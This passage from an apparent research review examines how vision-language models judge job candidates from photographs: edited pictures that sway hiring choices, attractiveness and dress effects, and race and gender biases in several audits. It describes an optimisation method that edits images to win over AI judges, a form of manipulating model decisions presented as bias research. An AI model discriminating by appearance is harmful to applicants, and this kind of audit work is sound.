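*Visual Persuasion* covers the newest models. Its researchers used software to make job candidates look more employable in their pictures. Nine VLMs, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, saw pairs of pictures and chose whom to hire. The researchers ran the same kind of test with pictures of products, houses and hotels.

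### How the editing worked

The researchers started with 100 computer-generated pictures of people who do not exist. An image editor, Google's Nano Banana, first followed a simple instruction to make each candidate more appealing for a job without changing the person's identity. The researchers then tried three ways of improving the picture further. The most successful, called competitive visual prompt optimization (CVPO), is a contest between two versions of the same candidate:

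1. The editor makes two versions of the picture.
2. Another Google model, Gemini 3 Flash, judges them three times, each time in the role of a different recruiter.
3. The judge describes what would have made it choose the losing picture.
4. A model turns these comments into three new editing instructions, and the editor carries them out.
5. The best of the three new pictures replaces the loser, and the next round begins.

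The contest runs until the votes are about even, for at most 30 rounds. It lasted 17.4 rounds on average across the four tasks. The second method, VisualFeedbackDescent (VFD), compares the best picture so far with one challenger at a time. In the third, VisualTextGrad (VTG), a language model criticises the written editing instruction, and the method doesn't compare pictures.

Models often favour whichever option comes first, as Rozado found with CVs. In the CVPO contest the judge therefore sees each pair in both orders, and its vote counts only if it picks the same picture both times. The researchers applied the same rule to the nine models they tested.

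This rule removes the effect of order, but it also makes a model's preference look stronger. Suppose that out of 100 pairs, a model picks the edited candidate in both orders for 60, picks the original in both orders for 20, and switches its choice when the order is reversed for the other 20. The rule drops those last 20, so the edited candidate wins 60 of 80 pairs, or 75%. Counting each inconsistent pair as half a win for each side would give 70%.

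The editing software could have changed the AI's choices easily by replacing a candidate with somebody else, so the researchers required every edited picture to show the same person, mainly through the editing instructions. To check this, they showed participants ten original and ten edited pictures at a time and asked them to match the pairs. Two participants tried to match each candidate, and both got it wrong for 10 of the 100 candidates, although two of the original people already looked alike.

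Even a correct match is weak evidence that the face stayed the same. An editor could make a woman look younger or slimmer, and a participant might still recognise her among ten quite different people.

### Which candidates the models and people chose

In the final test, the researchers asked the model to act as a recruiting agent and choose which of two candidates it would recommend hiring. They gave it a picture of each candidate but no résumé or job description. The two pictures seem to have shown different people, because the researchers excluded comparisons of an image with itself. Everyone appeared in original and edited versions, so differences between people should largely average out.

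In each of the four tasks, the first simple edit raised a picture's chance of selection by roughly 20 to 40 percentage points, averaged over the models. With CVPO, and with all four tasks combined, the models chose original pictures in 22% to 33% of the comparisons that included one, and the final edited pictures in 67% to 73%. GPT-5.2 had the smallest gap between the two, at 35 points, and Qwen3-VL had the largest, at 51.

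The researchers recruited 154 people for three studies, and 64 of them compared original pictures with edited ones. The table shows how often these 64 chose each version when deciding whom to hire.

| Editing method | Original | After the first edit | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVPO | 18.6% | 68.6% | 72.1% |
| VFD | 14.3% | 70.3% | 72.7% |
| VTG | 16.0% | 70.9% | 67.9% |

People favoured the edited pictures more strongly in hiring than in any other task. The first edit produced nearly all of the effect, raising a candidate's chance of being chosen by 50 to 56 percentage points, compared with at most about 40 for the models. Later rounds of editing made no significant difference. The human sample was small, but nothing in these figures suggests that the models exaggerate the human preference.

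People and models agreed much less when both pictures were final versions made by different methods. VTG's pictures won only 13% to 31% of the models' comparisons across the four tasks. Another 50 people chose the three methods' pictures about equally often, with win rates of 48% to 52% overall and 47% to 56% in hiring. Unlike VTG, CVPO and VFD used a VLM to choose between pictures, so they may have found details that appeal to VLMs but that people barely notice.

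An applicant could exploit this with ordinary software. A commercial image editor produced the final pictures from written instructions. For hiring, even the first instruction, which anyone could write, had a large effect on people.

### Suits, offices and smiles

To find out what the software had changed, the researchers asked a VLM to describe the differences between each original and its final version. They then grouped similar descriptions and had a language model summarise each group, repeating this until a few themes covered all 100 candidates.

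All three editing methods made similar kinds of changes. They replaced casual and athletic clothes with suits, blazers and ties, and plain backgrounds with offices or city views. They cropped full-body pictures to the head and shoulders or the waist. They also made candidates smile and gave some of them glasses, and CVPO added desks and tablets.

Clothes changed so often partly because the judge was instructed to comment on context, appearance, clothing and accessories, and the model that proposed edits was instructed to use the same features. The direction of the change is more informative, since every method moved towards business clothes. The editor and the judge both came from Google, but models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Alibaba also preferred the edited pictures overall.

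The researchers then gave the editor a single instruction containing all five CVPO themes. The resulting candidates did slightly better than those from the full contest. This confirms that the five changes together make a candidate more likely to win, but it does not show which of them matter.

The researchers' own model of choice makes the problem clear. It gives each picture *x* a utility *U*(*x*), and the probability of choosing picture *a* over picture *b* is

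P(*a* over *b*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[*U*(*a*) − *U*(*b*)])).

The regression results imply that human participants in the hiring task chose the edited candidate over an original one in about 83% of direct comparisons, a utility gap of ln(0.826/0.174) ≈ 1.56. If the effects of the edits add up, this gap is the sum of the effects of changing the clothes, background, cropping, expression and office objects. The suit could account for anywhere from none to all of it. To measure the suit's effect, an experimenter would have to add the suit and change nothing else.

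The starting pictures also exaggerate the contrast an employer would normally see. Few applicants send a full-body picture in athletic clothes, and Oh and colleagues found a much smaller penalty in their human experiments once they left out suits and ties. A model that chooses a headshot in a suit over a full-body picture in sportswear might still choose two ordinary shirts equally often.

The hiring results do not compare men with women or one racial group with another.

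### Making the two pictures more alike

The researchers also tested a countermeasure. Before the choice, a model looks for every difference between the two pictures in clothing, accessories, background and other features. It writes instructions to remove these differences while keeping each person's identity, and the editor applies them. The researchers ran this process once or three times.

Three rounds brought the models' choices closer to an even split than one round did, but the models still favored the edited candidates. The models also changed their answers more often when the order of the pictures changed, which is consistent with a weaker preference between the candidates.

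The regression results for people give a more exact estimate for hiring. After three rounds, participants chose the edited candidate about 58% of the time, down from 83%. The utility gap fell from 1.56 to 0.32, or by roughly four-fifths. Some of the change may reflect who took part, because the earlier study had 64 participants and the later one had a different group of 40.

The process also gives the unedited candidate some of the edited candidate's features, so it does more than restore the original photographs. Both candidates might end up in a blazer in front of an office. An employer who wants to ignore appearance can more simply remove the photographs before giving the applications to the model, but someone choosing a sofa or a hotel room from its picture doesn't have that option.

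### Photographs added to résumés

A model given only pictures of candidates must choose by appearance. In *Blinded by Context*, Kim, Ryu and colleagues (2025) also gave models a résumé and a job description, and measured how much a picture changed the score.

The researchers had GPT-4o write résumés for three jobs at an invented technology company: interface designer, software developer and regulatory specialist. Each job had one weak and one middling candidate, because a picture is more likely to matter when the résumé alone does not make the decision obvious. The résumés contained no names, and nearly all the employers and universities were fictional.

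Kim and colleagues then generated 3,000 pictures of the kind people post on social media. The pictures showed white, Black and Asian men and women in 25 settings, such as an office, a restaurant and a golf course. The image software was meant to keep the same face from one setting to the next. Kim and colleagues had the models rate each candidate on ten questions about education, skills, experience and personality, then added up the ratings. A one-point rise in the total therefore means that one rating rose by one step, or that several ratings changed by a net one step.

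The most useful comparison for dress is between the professional portraits and the casual pictures. The portraits show people posing in formal clothes in a studio, an office or a lobby, on a rooftop, or by a glass wall. The casual pictures show people by a wall, at home, in a park, in a restaurant or by the sea. For each group, the table gives the average change from the résumé-only score across the five settings, calculated from the published results. The last column uses unrounded figures.

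| Model | Professional portrait | Casual picture | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +1.50 | +0.45 | +1.05 |
| GPT-4o-mini | +2.29 | +1.38 | +0.91 |
| LLaVA-OneVision 7B | +1.76 | +1.54 | +0.23 |
| InternVL2.5 8B | +0.57 | +0.41 | +0.17 |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | +1.73 | +1.67 | +0.06 |
| LLaVA-OneVision 72B | +4.57 | +4.54 | +0.04 |
| InternVL2.5 26B | −0.72 | −0.67 | −0.05 |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | −0.97 | +1.12 | −2.10 |

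Most models gave candidates higher scores when a photograph was added, but whether the photograph was professional or casual often made little difference. LLaVA-OneVision 72B added about four and a half points for either kind. This bonus would hardly change the ranking if every applicant sent a photograph, but if only some did, the others would be at a serious disadvantage.

Only the two OpenAI models clearly preferred the professional portraits, by about a point. The smaller Qwen model strongly preferred the casual pictures. These models are older than the ones in *Visual Persuasion*, and several are small, so newer systems may behave more consistently. Still, the results give reason not to assume that all VLMs reward formal dress when they also have a résumé.

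Kim and colleagues also added paragraphs about hobbies, such as rock climbing and baking, to the same résumés. These raised GPT-4o's total by about 0.2 points on average, compared with 1.5 for a professional portrait, so extra information about the candidate does not fully explain the portrait bonus.

How many applicants a one-point bonus would move onto a shortlist depends on how close together their totals are.

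### When is a score change a halo effect?

Kim and colleagues were looking for a halo effect, in which a good impression of one quality spills over into judgements of unrelated ones. They did not count every score change as a halo effect. They also asked each model to explain its ratings, and measured how far the explanation strayed from the résumé. For an explanation with *N* clauses, the irrelevance score is

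*I* = (1/*N*) Σ<sub>i</sub> (1 − max<sub>j</sub> cos(*e<sub>i</sub>*, *r<sub>j</sub>*))²,

where *e<sub>i</sub>* is a list of numbers representing the meaning of clause *i*, *r<sub>j</sub>* represents part *j* of the résumé, and the cosine measures how similar the two are. A clause that closely matches something in the résumé adds almost nothing to the score. A clause about the candidate's confident smile adds more.

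Kim and colleagues counted a change in ratings caused by the picture as a halo effect only if the irrelevance score mediated the change and no significant effect remained after controlling for that score. By this standard, GPT-4o-mini showed almost no halo effect, even though professional portraits raised its total more than GPT-4o's.

The score changes are better evidence for an applicant or an auditor. A model's written explanation may leave out what influenced its rating, so a photograph can influence the rating without making the explanation less relevant. The last condition also treats a non-significant effect as zero, which is the mistake the newscaster experiment illustrated. An applicant who loses a place because of a photograph is harmed just as much whether or not the effect meets the definition of a halo.

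### The same man against different backgrounds

The professional portraits differ from the casual pictures in background and posture as well as clothes. Background could explain much of GPT-4o's preference, because its scores also varied among the portraits, which all showed formal clothes. A rooftop portrait added 1.0 points and an office portrait added 1.9. This 0.9-point difference is almost as large as the one between professional and casual pictures.

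Kim and colleagues tested background more directly with 120 silent five-second video clips of a white man in a remote interview from an office, a café or a house. Seven models scored the same résumés with and without a clip.

GPT-4o-mini's scores changed most, rising by 2.5 points with the office, 2.2 with the café and 2.0 with the house. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave lower scores with all three, by 0.3 points for the office and 1.0 for the house. Five of the seven models gave a higher score with the office than with the house, by up to 0.7 points. Gemini 1.5 Flash gave its highest score with the café.

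These differences are modest, and the clips show only one man, but they are large enough to matter in an experiment on clothes. If an image editor puts a candidate in a blazer and also turns the living room behind him into an office, the room may account for a few tenths of a point of any change in his rating.

### Attractiveness as a rival explanation

Clothes can also make a person look more or less attractive, and models respond to attractiveness even when the clothes stay the same. Gulati, D'Incà and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Beauty and the Bias* with photographs of 462 real people in identical clothes, with neutral expressions and plain backgrounds. They used a selfie app's beauty filter to make a second version of each face. In an earlier study, human raters had found 96.1% of the faces more attractive with the filter and none less attractive.

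Seven open VLMs with 4 to 13 billion parameters answered 91 forced-choice questions about each picture, such as whether the person was confident or insecure, or a doctor or a nurse. The models answered each question 12 times per picture, with three random seeds for each of four arrangements of the options. Gulati and colleagues tested whether the share of answers that chose a particular option differed between the filtered and unfiltered faces.

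Attractiveness made a significant difference in most of the questions. The paper's abstract gives an average of 86.2% across the models, but the seven figures in its results average 83.8%, ranging from 79.1% for Phi 3.5 to 90.1% for DeepSeek. Attractiveness made a difference in an average of 92.6% of the 33 questions that contrasted a good trait with a bad one. In nearly all of these, the models linked the filtered face with the good trait.

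These percentages count the questions that showed a detectable difference, not the size of the differences. With 462 people and 12 answers for each picture, a test can detect even small differences. The models also had no résumé and made no hiring decision, and guessing that someone is a doctor is different from judging whether she would be a good one. The photographs' licences ruled out models that run on a company's servers, such as GPT-4, so the result covers only fairly small open models.

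Even so, the experiment shows that changing only the face can affect how a VLM judges someone's character. This could complicate a dress experiment in two ways.

The first is that the clothes make the candidate more attractive. Suppose a sweatshirt lowers a woman's competence rating by 0.6 points compared with a blazer, and lowers her attractiveness rating by 0.4 points. If the model's competence rating rises by half a point for each point of attractiveness, then attractiveness accounts for 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 of the 0.6 points. The total penalty is still 0.6 points, but the model's association of blazers with ability would explain at most 0.4 of them.

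The second is that the editing software changes the face along with the clothes. If it smooths the woman's skin when it adds the blazer, the 0.2 points could come from her skin rather than her clothes, and the experiment would overstate the dress penalty. This is a risk in *Visual Persuasion*, where the software also changed expressions, hair and cropping. The risk is much smaller in the study by Oh and colleagues, who combined the same photograph of a face with different clothes.

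Attractiveness may also help explain why almost any picture raised the scores in the résumé experiment. Kim and colleagues asked for a good-looking face in every picture and used GPT-4o to filter out those that did not fit. The experiment therefore compared applications without a face to applications with an attractive one. Plainer faces might have raised the scores less, or even lowered them.

In all seven models that Gulati and colleagues tested, attractiveness had a stronger effect for women than for men, as it did when people rated the same faces. If a better outfit makes women and men equally more attractive, a model with this difference will still show a larger dress effect for women. The effect of attractiveness was also weaker for Asian and Black faces, so differences in dress penalties between racial groups could arise in the same way.

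An outfit can make a woman seem more attractive but less competent. Viewers in the newscaster experiment rated the woman less competent in sexualised dress, and a separate group rated that dress more sexually attractive than the cycling uniform. A VLM that has learned to reward attractiveness might give her a higher score in the red dress. It would then differ from the human viewers, even though people also reward beauty and notice clothes.

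### Headscarves, natural hair and dress on different people

None of these three studies tested headscarves, natural hair or sexualised dress, so they give no reason to assume that VLMs repeat the human penalties. Other researchers may have tested these.

Headscarves are the most important omission, because the evidence of a human penalty comes from real employers. A VLM could mark down the same woman when she covers her hair, as German employers did, but it could also ignore the headscarf or favour her because of training against religious bias. A preference for suits over sportswear does not show which is more likely, since a woman can wear a headscarf with a blazer.

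*Visual Persuasion* reports that, with VFD, the changes that made candidates more employable included replacing "traditional" clothing with business suits and restyling hair texture. If the traditional clothing was religious or ethnic dress, or if the software straightened Black women's hair, the judge's preferences would resemble penalties that human applicants face. But the summaries do not identify the garments, the hairstyles or the people. The software also made many other changes to the same pictures, so these ones may not have influenced the judge.

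To compare AI models with people on natural hair, a study would also have to cover more than one industry, because Koval and Rosette found that people penalized it in consulting but not in advertising. *Visual Persuasion* did not name a job, and the jobs in the résumé experiment were all at one technology company.

Kim and colleagues came closest to testing dress across racial groups, with pictures that show all six groups in every setting. They compared how three of the smaller models scored the groups. LLaVA-OneVision 7B scored men higher than women, by about 0.1 points for Asian candidates and 0.8 for white ones. Qwen2-VL 7B gave Black candidates the highest scores. InternVL2.5 8B tended to score men higher among white and Asian candidates, but women higher among Black ones.

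In LLaVA-OneVision 7B, white men's advantage was largest in pictures of indoor hobbies such as cooking and meditation, so the setting may have changed the gap between groups. But a picture of someone cooking differs from a formal portrait in posture and background as well as clothes, and Kim and colleagues did not report testing whether clothes changed the gap.

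## Different faces in the same clothes: race and gender in AI judgements

Vision-language models respond to the race and gender of a face even when the clothes, pose and background stay the same. The strength and direction of the response depend on the question. Models asked which of two people looked better paid favoured men by a wide margin, while models asked whether a qualified candidate deserved an interview treated women and men almost alike, on average.

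### Ten versions of each photograph

*Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses 48 real photographs, eight each of chief executives, doctors, lawyers, teachers, nurses and cooks. The researchers used Google's image editor Nano Banana Pro to make ten versions of each photograph, one of a woman and one of a man from each of five groups: white, Black, Asian, Latino and Middle Eastern. They instructed the editor to change the face and keep the clothes, pose, expression, approximate age and background.

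This reverses the design of Oh and colleagues, who kept the face the same and changed the clothes. If a model prefers the man in a pair, his jacket cannot be the reason, because the woman is wearing the same one. But the experiment cannot show whether the jacket helps him more than it helps her, since nobody appears in two outfits.

The editing worked fairly well. The pictures changed about six times as much inside the face region as outside it. GPT-4o recognised the intended gender in every picture it checked and the intended race in 97.9% of them. But the expression changed in about 12% of the versions, and hair and collars sometimes changed too. The editing also left some pictures with a woman's face on a man's body, or the reverse. The gap between men's and women's estimated salaries was about a third larger in those pictures, but it also appeared where face and body matched.

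### Two faces side by side

In the forced-choice task, a model saw two versions of the same photograph and chose which person looked more likely to have a high income, which looked more likely to be well educated, or which it would feel more comfortable asking for directions. Each of the 48 photographs had ten versions, which make 45 pairs, so there were 2,160 comparisons for each question. As in *Visual Persuasion*, a result counted only if the model picked the same person when the two images were shown in either order.

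All four models in this task favoured men on income, where white men often won and Black women often lost to nearly every other group. The models favoured women on safety. On education, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to choose men, while Llama 3.2 90B and Qwen3-VL-Plus gave weaker and more mixed results.

The table shows how lopsided the choices were between pairs of groups, such as Black women and Asian men. Each figure is the share of wins that went to the group that won more often, averaged over the 45 pairings and calculated from the published results. Random guessing would give just under 60%, because luck alone would put one group slightly ahead in each pairing.

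| Model | Income | Education | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93% | 92% | 68% |
| GPT-5 | 92% | 89% | 72% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 89% | 68% | 76% |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 88% | 75% | 79% |

These preferences are strong, but the prompt told the models to "approximate how people in society might intuitively judge others", even if those judgements reflected stereotypes, rather than to give their own judgements. A sociologist could give the same answers without sharing the stereotype. Chen and colleagues tried other descriptions of how the two pictures were related, but they did not test the task without this instruction. They also did not show the pairs to people, so it is unknown whether the models predicted human judgements correctly.

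The researchers discarded 19.2% of the comparisons overall, with rates of 13.4% for income, 9.4% for education and 35% for safety. In 87% of the discarded comparisons the model had refused to answer, and in the rest its choice changed with the order of the pictures. The published total of 6,480 comparisons is what a single model would produce, so these rates may not describe all four models. Refusals affected women and men equally. But on the safety question, the share of comparisons kept differed by about 11 percentage points between racial groups, which makes the racial results for safety less reliable.

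### One face at a time

Chen and colleagues also showed the models one picture at a time and asked them to choose the person's salary bracket, from under $20,000 to over $100,000, or one of four levels of education. This prompt told the model to judge only by appearance and did not mention society or stereotypes. A fifth model, DeepSeek-VL2, gave nearly the same answer to every picture, so we can learn little from it about differences between groups.

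The other four models estimated higher salaries for men than for women and, in most cases, lower salaries for other groups than for white people. These gaps were single-digit percentages, much smaller than those in the forced choices, and many could be due to chance. Across the four models and two questions, only one of the eight gender gaps and four of the eight racial gaps were clearly different from zero once the researchers allowed for the small number of photographs. In the forced-choice task, 11 of 12 gender effects and 10 of 12 racial effects passed the same test.

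The gender gap in GPT-5's judgements of education also reversed. It tended to choose the man as the better educated of two people, but gave women slightly higher estimates when it saw one face at a time. Both tasks used the same pictures, so the difference must come from the format or the instructions, unless it is noise in the smaller effect.

The choice of editing software also mattered. Chen and colleagues edited 12 of the photographs again with an OpenAI model and compared the direction of each gap, occupation by occupation. In five of 12 sets of comparisons, the gaps ran in the same direction with both editors only half the time, as expected by chance. The researchers conclude that their results do not depend on a single editor, which is fair for the finding that answers vary between groups. But the check gives little support for the direction of any particular gap. It also used only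 two photographs per occupation, which may explain some of the disagreement.

### Recommended salaries

The salary task most closely resembles an employer's decision. The researchers asked GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.2 90B to act as a hiring manager and recommend an annual salary based on a job title, a short biography and a photograph. They combined 50 biographies for each occupation with all 80 edited photographs, which gave 4,000 applications per occupation and 24,000 in total. They removed names and gendered pronouns from the biographies, so only the face revealed race and gender.

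The gaps varied in size, and sometimes in direction, between occupations. They were largest for chief executives, for whom some models recommended much lower pay when the candidate was not white. Gender gaps were usually smaller than racial ones.

Averages can mislead here because the models occasionally recommended enormous salaries. If a model recommends $400,000 for 99 candidates and $5 million for one, the average is $446,000, more than 11% above the figure for the 99. Such outliers may be why the racial difference for chief executives was statistically significant for Llama (*p* = .019) but not for GPT-5 (*p* = .133) or Gemini (*p* = .478).

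The salaries Llama assigned differed by race in all six occupations, and in four of them the racial gap also differed between women and men. Gemini's salaries showed significant racial differences for cooks, nurses and teachers. For GPT-5, only one of 18 tests was significant, about as many as chance alone would produce. The evidence for a salary penalty is good for Llama, patchy for Gemini and very weak for GPT-5.

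Clothes may account for some of the differences between occupations. The chief executives and the cooks were different people, presumably dressed for their jobs. A model might respond to race more strongly when the candidate wears a suit, or when the job title is "CEO", and the experiment cannot separate these two effects.

None of the tasks required a model to judge whether a person was competent or should get the job, so the results do not measure a competence penalty. A model could recommend hiring a woman and still recommend lower pay for her, as *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* found for résumés without photographs.

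### Ordinary photographs and edited ones

Ordinary photographs of people of different races and genders also differ in clothes, setting and picture quality. To see how much these differences matter, Chen and colleagues compared Gemini's answers for their edited pictures, shown one at a time, with its answers for VisBias, an earlier collection of ordinary photographs.

They measured how far each group's answers departed from the answers for everyone. Let *p<sub>g</sub>* be the distribution of answers for group *g*, *p* the distribution for all groups together, and *m* the average of the two. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is

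JSD = ½ KL(*p<sub>g</sub>*, *m*) + ½ KL(*p*, *m*), where KL(*p*, *m*) = Σ<sub>o</sub> *p*(*o*) log[*p*(*o*)/*m*(*o*)]

and the sum runs over the possible answers *o*. It is zero if a group receives exactly the same mix of answers as everyone else, and it grows as the mixes diverge. It does not show whether a group received better or worse answers.

| Group | Salary, ordinary photographs | Salary, edited faces | Education, ordinary photographs | Education, edited faces |
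|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 7.5 | 4.2 | 4.0 | 0.8 |
| Men | 11.7 | 4.7 | 7.0 | 0.8 |
| White | 6.8 | 2.6 | 9.5 | 0.5 |
| Black | 19.4 | 3.9 | 2.5 | 4.9 |
| Asian | 12.6 | 3.1 | 7.5 | 2.1 |
| Latino | 11.5 | 4.7 | 0.9 | 2.7 |
| Middle Eastern | 25.8 | 2.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

For salary, every group stood out more in the ordinary photographs than in the edited ones, and Black people stood out about five times as much. This suggests that clothes and surroundings produce a large part of the difference an auditor would find in ordinary photographs. For education, the edited faces showed larger differences for Black, Latino and Middle Eastern people, so ordinary photographs can also hide a model's response to race. The comparison covers only one model, and it is rough because the two collections show different people and a small group can stand out by chance.

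In controlled pictures, changing a face's apparent race may also change how attractive it looks. Alvero, Dennison and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, tested 27 image generators, including Nano Banana Pro. On two automated measures of attractiveness, every generator's white faces scored higher than its Black faces, by an average of 0.61 and 0.74 standard deviations. The gaps in photographs of real people were 0.23 and 0.38. The generators made new faces from written prompts, which is a different task from editing a photograph. But if editing tools produce the same bias, some of the penalty for Black faces would be a penalty for looking less attractive.

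An image-editing model might also exaggerate racial features. In *Physiognomy Revisited*, Datta, Dutta and KhudaBukhsh (2026) asked image models from Google and OpenAI to make computer-generated faces look Hispanic, white, Black or Asian. A classifier could tell the Hispanic versions from the white ones with 99.8% accuracy, and Datta and colleagues argue that the models often accentuate stereotypes. The accuracy alone is weak evidence of that, since any successful edit would make the groups easy to tell apart. The study's prompts also asked for a sexual orientation and, unlike the prompt Chen and colleagues used, did not warn against caricature.

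The study of beauty filters by Gulati and colleagues avoids this problem because it used faces of real people of different races, all in identical clothes. Gender made a significant difference in an average of 76% of the 91 questions, and race in 62%. When gender affected a choice between a typically male and a typically female job, the models always linked men's faces with the male job. Race affected about 36% of the choices between jobs with racial stereotypes, and 93% of those effects fitted the stereotype. As with attractiveness, these percentages measure how widespread the effects were, not how large.

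### Smiles, lighting and pose

Two portraits can differ in more than race and gender. In *Social perception of faces in a vision-language model*, Hausladen, Knott and colleagues (2024) used 18,000 computer-generated faces to measure how much other features matter. They turned each of 100 starting faces into a woman and a man from each of three racial groups (Asian, Black and white). They then varied age, smile, lighting and pose separately, so that the effect of a smile could not be mistaken for the effect of race.

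The model was CLIP, which does not answer questions but measures, as a cosine, how closely a picture matches a phrase. For competence, the researchers calculated

score = cos(face, "a photo of a competent person") − cos(face, "a photo of a person"),

and repeated this with other wordings and with words for warmth, such as "friendly". Subtracting the neutral phrase matters because CLIP matched even "a photo of a person" more closely with Asian women and less closely with Black men than with the other groups.

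Smiling changed the scores more than age did, and lighting changed them about as much as age. Lighting and pose moved the scores for good and bad traits in the same direction. A face in flat light matched both kinds of words more closely, so lighting seems to affect how easily CLIP links a face to any trait. Smiling, however, raised the scores for good traits and lowered those for bad ones, making the associations more favourable.

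The effect of a smile also depended on race and gender. Black women had the lowest competence scores of the six groups among the faces that smiled least, but the highest among those that smiled most. An audit of the same model could therefore find a penalty for Black women if it used unsmiling portraits and an advantage if it used smiling ones. The effect of age also varied, with competence scores falling with age for white and Black women but staying roughly constant for men.

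These patterns were much harder to see when Hausladen and colleagues used two collections of ordinary photographs, including UTKFace. Differences in smiling, light and pose probably obscured them. The study tested only one version of CLIP, and a stronger association with the word "competent" is not a hiring decision. Still, the study is a good reason to control facial expression when testing newer models, and to be cautious about small differences between groups in uncontrolled pictures.

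### Questions that allow "cannot tell"

FairLens, the benchmark by Khazaie and colleagues, uses 1,505 faces from UTKFace. Eight models each answered 38 multiple-choice questions about every face, 21 about hiring and the rest about law enforcement and healthcare. The pictures are cropped tightly around the face and show little or no clothing, so FairLens cannot test the effect of dress.

The study's main measure of unequal treatment is the parity gap. For each group, the researchers counted how often a model gave an adverse answer, such as refusing an interview or calling someone a suspect. The gap is the difference between the highest and lowest group rates. GPT-5.2 had the smallest average gap, at 0.2 percentage points, and Llama-3.2-Vision had the largest, at 6.2.

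Llama-3.2-Vision gave unsupported answers to 99% of the questions that a face cannot settle, and this rate differed by only 0.7 points across groups. The measure counts how often a model gives any label, so it can miss differences in which labels each group receives. For example, a model that called every man a doctor and every woman a nurse would have a difference of zero.

The hiring results need particular care because 15 of the 21 hiring questions did not offer "Cannot tell" as an answer. Twelve of those 15 stated that the candidate was qualified or had done well in an interview, then asked whether to invite or shortlist them, and the correct answer was always yes. Ovis2.5, InternVL3, Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL gave the expected answer to at least 95% of all the hiring questions, and Llama-3.2-Vision to 54%.

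GPT-5.2's accuracy was only 67%, which is surprising for such a capable model. It may have refused to judge candidates from photographs, even when the question allowed only yes or no. The scoring counts an answer that matches none of the options as incorrect but does not seem to count it as adverse, so refusals would lower GPT-5.2's accuracy while keeping its parity gap small. The published results do not show whether the model refused.

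The average hiring gap across the eight models was 2.2 points for gender and 1.9 for race. Small gaps can still be large ratios. Qwen3-VL gave adverse answers for 1.4% of men and 0.3% of women, so men received them 4.8 times as often. For Qwen2.5-VL the rates were 3.5% and 0.8%. But 98.6% of men and 99.7% of women received no adverse answer from Qwen3-VL. If these were selection rates, the men's rate would be 99% of the women's, far above the four-fifths threshold.

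Khazaie and colleagues report no confidence intervals. The gender gaps for the two Qwen models each come from about 25,000 answers, so they are probably not due to chance, but a gap of 0.2 points could easily be due to chance. The photographs also differ in expression and lighting, so even a reliable gap between men and women may not come from gender alone.

Some models' free-text answers were less reassuring. Another AI model checked each answer for bias based on appearance and flagged about 17% of the hiring answers on average, from 1% for GPT-5.2 to 33% for CogVLM. It flagged 10% of InternVL3's, although InternVL3 had answered 98% of the multiple-choice hiring questions correctly. These rates are probably higher than ordinary requests would produce, because one of the prompts asked what concerns a recruiter might have about the person, which invites comments on appearance.

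### Why the two tests seem to disagree

GPT-5 strongly favoured some groups over others in the forced choices, while GPT-5.2 treated groups almost identically in FairLens. These are different models, but a single model could also produce both results, for several reasons.

A forced choice measures how consistently a model favours one person, not how strongly. Suppose a model scores a man at 81 points and a woman with the same clothes and background at 80. If it does this for every pair of photographs, the man wins every comparison by a single point. The four models' salary estimates fit this explanation, since their choices about income were lopsided but the gaps between their estimates were modest. Rozado found something similar with CVs, where models often chose the woman from a pair but scored women only slightly higher.

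Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) make the same criticism of forced choices in *Mind the Gap*, a study of values. A model can give the same one-letter answer whether it strongly prefers an option, barely prefers it or is unsure. When they allowed 24 language models to answer "equal preference" or "depends" in abstract comparisons of values, every model did so at least 48% of the time.

The best direct evidence comes from *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues, 2026), which tested language models on the same content with one person at a time and with pairs, without pictures. A model might have to say whether a school should hire Mary, or which of Mary and James it should hire. In one set of questions, about who should receive something desirable, Llama 3.1 70B showed almost no gender gap when it considered one person at a time, but it picked the woman about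 89% of the time when it had to choose between a woman and a man. But Qwen3.6-35B, a newer model, chose close to evenly between them in the same test.

The two formats gave similar results when the prompt contained enough information to answer the question. This helps explain the small hiring gaps in FairLens. Most of its hiring questions included a statement that the candidate was qualified, whereas the forced choices about income gave the model no information about the two people except their faces.

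A model that usually declines to choose between two people can still favour one gender when it does choose, so abstention rates alone don't show whether it is fair. When Marcuzzi and colleagues added "Prefer not to answer" to the choice between two people, Llama 3.1 70B took that option 92% of the time, but its remaining answers favoured one gender by about 66% to 34%. OpenAI's open model with 120 billion parameters abstained 96% of the time, and its remaining answers were split almost evenly.

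The instructions may matter as much as the format. Chen and colleagues told the models to predict society's stereotypes, while Khazaie and colleagues mostly asked for the models' own recommendations. A model can predict that people associate high incomes with white men and still recommend a qualified Black woman for interview. The two studies' results are therefore compatible, and the forced choices are weak evidence of how the same models would screen applicants.

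### Which format is closer to shortlisting?

A screening model that scores each application separately is most like the tasks that showed one face at a time. The salary task is the closest of these tests, because the model saw a biography as well as a face and had to give a number. But setting pay is a different decision from choosing whom to interview.

Forced choices exaggerate how much a model's bias would affect an ordinary shortlist, because real applicants differ in more than their faces. Suppose a model gives men one extra point, and scores otherwise follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points. A man would then outrank a woman with an identical application every time, but a randomly chosen man would outrank a randomly chosen woman only about 53% of the time.

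The yes-or-no questions in FairLens have the opposite problem. If a model approves nearly every qualified candidate, its answers can't differ much between groups. But when an employer has 30 qualified applicants and five interview slots, a small preference that never changes a "yes" to a "no" could still determine who gets an interview.

Some employers may also put several applications into one prompt and ask for the best candidate. The forced-choice results are more relevant to such comparisons. Marcuzzi and colleagues advise users to have the models assess people one at a time where possible. They also found that asking a model to reason step by step strengthened its preferences in direct comparisons. Llama 3.1 70B picked the woman 89% of the time with that instruction and about 62% of the time without it. An employer who adds such an instruction to make decisions more careful could therefore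 widen the gap between groups.

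## Commercial screening products and the audits the law requires

It is unclear how many of the hiring products on sale in 2026 score an applicant's photograph or video. One large vendor, HireVue, stopped analysing faces in 2020, and another, Retorio, now presents itself mainly as a coaching company. The audit that New York City requires for hiring software compares selection rates by sex and race, so it cannot reveal a penalty for dress.

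### What the vendors sell

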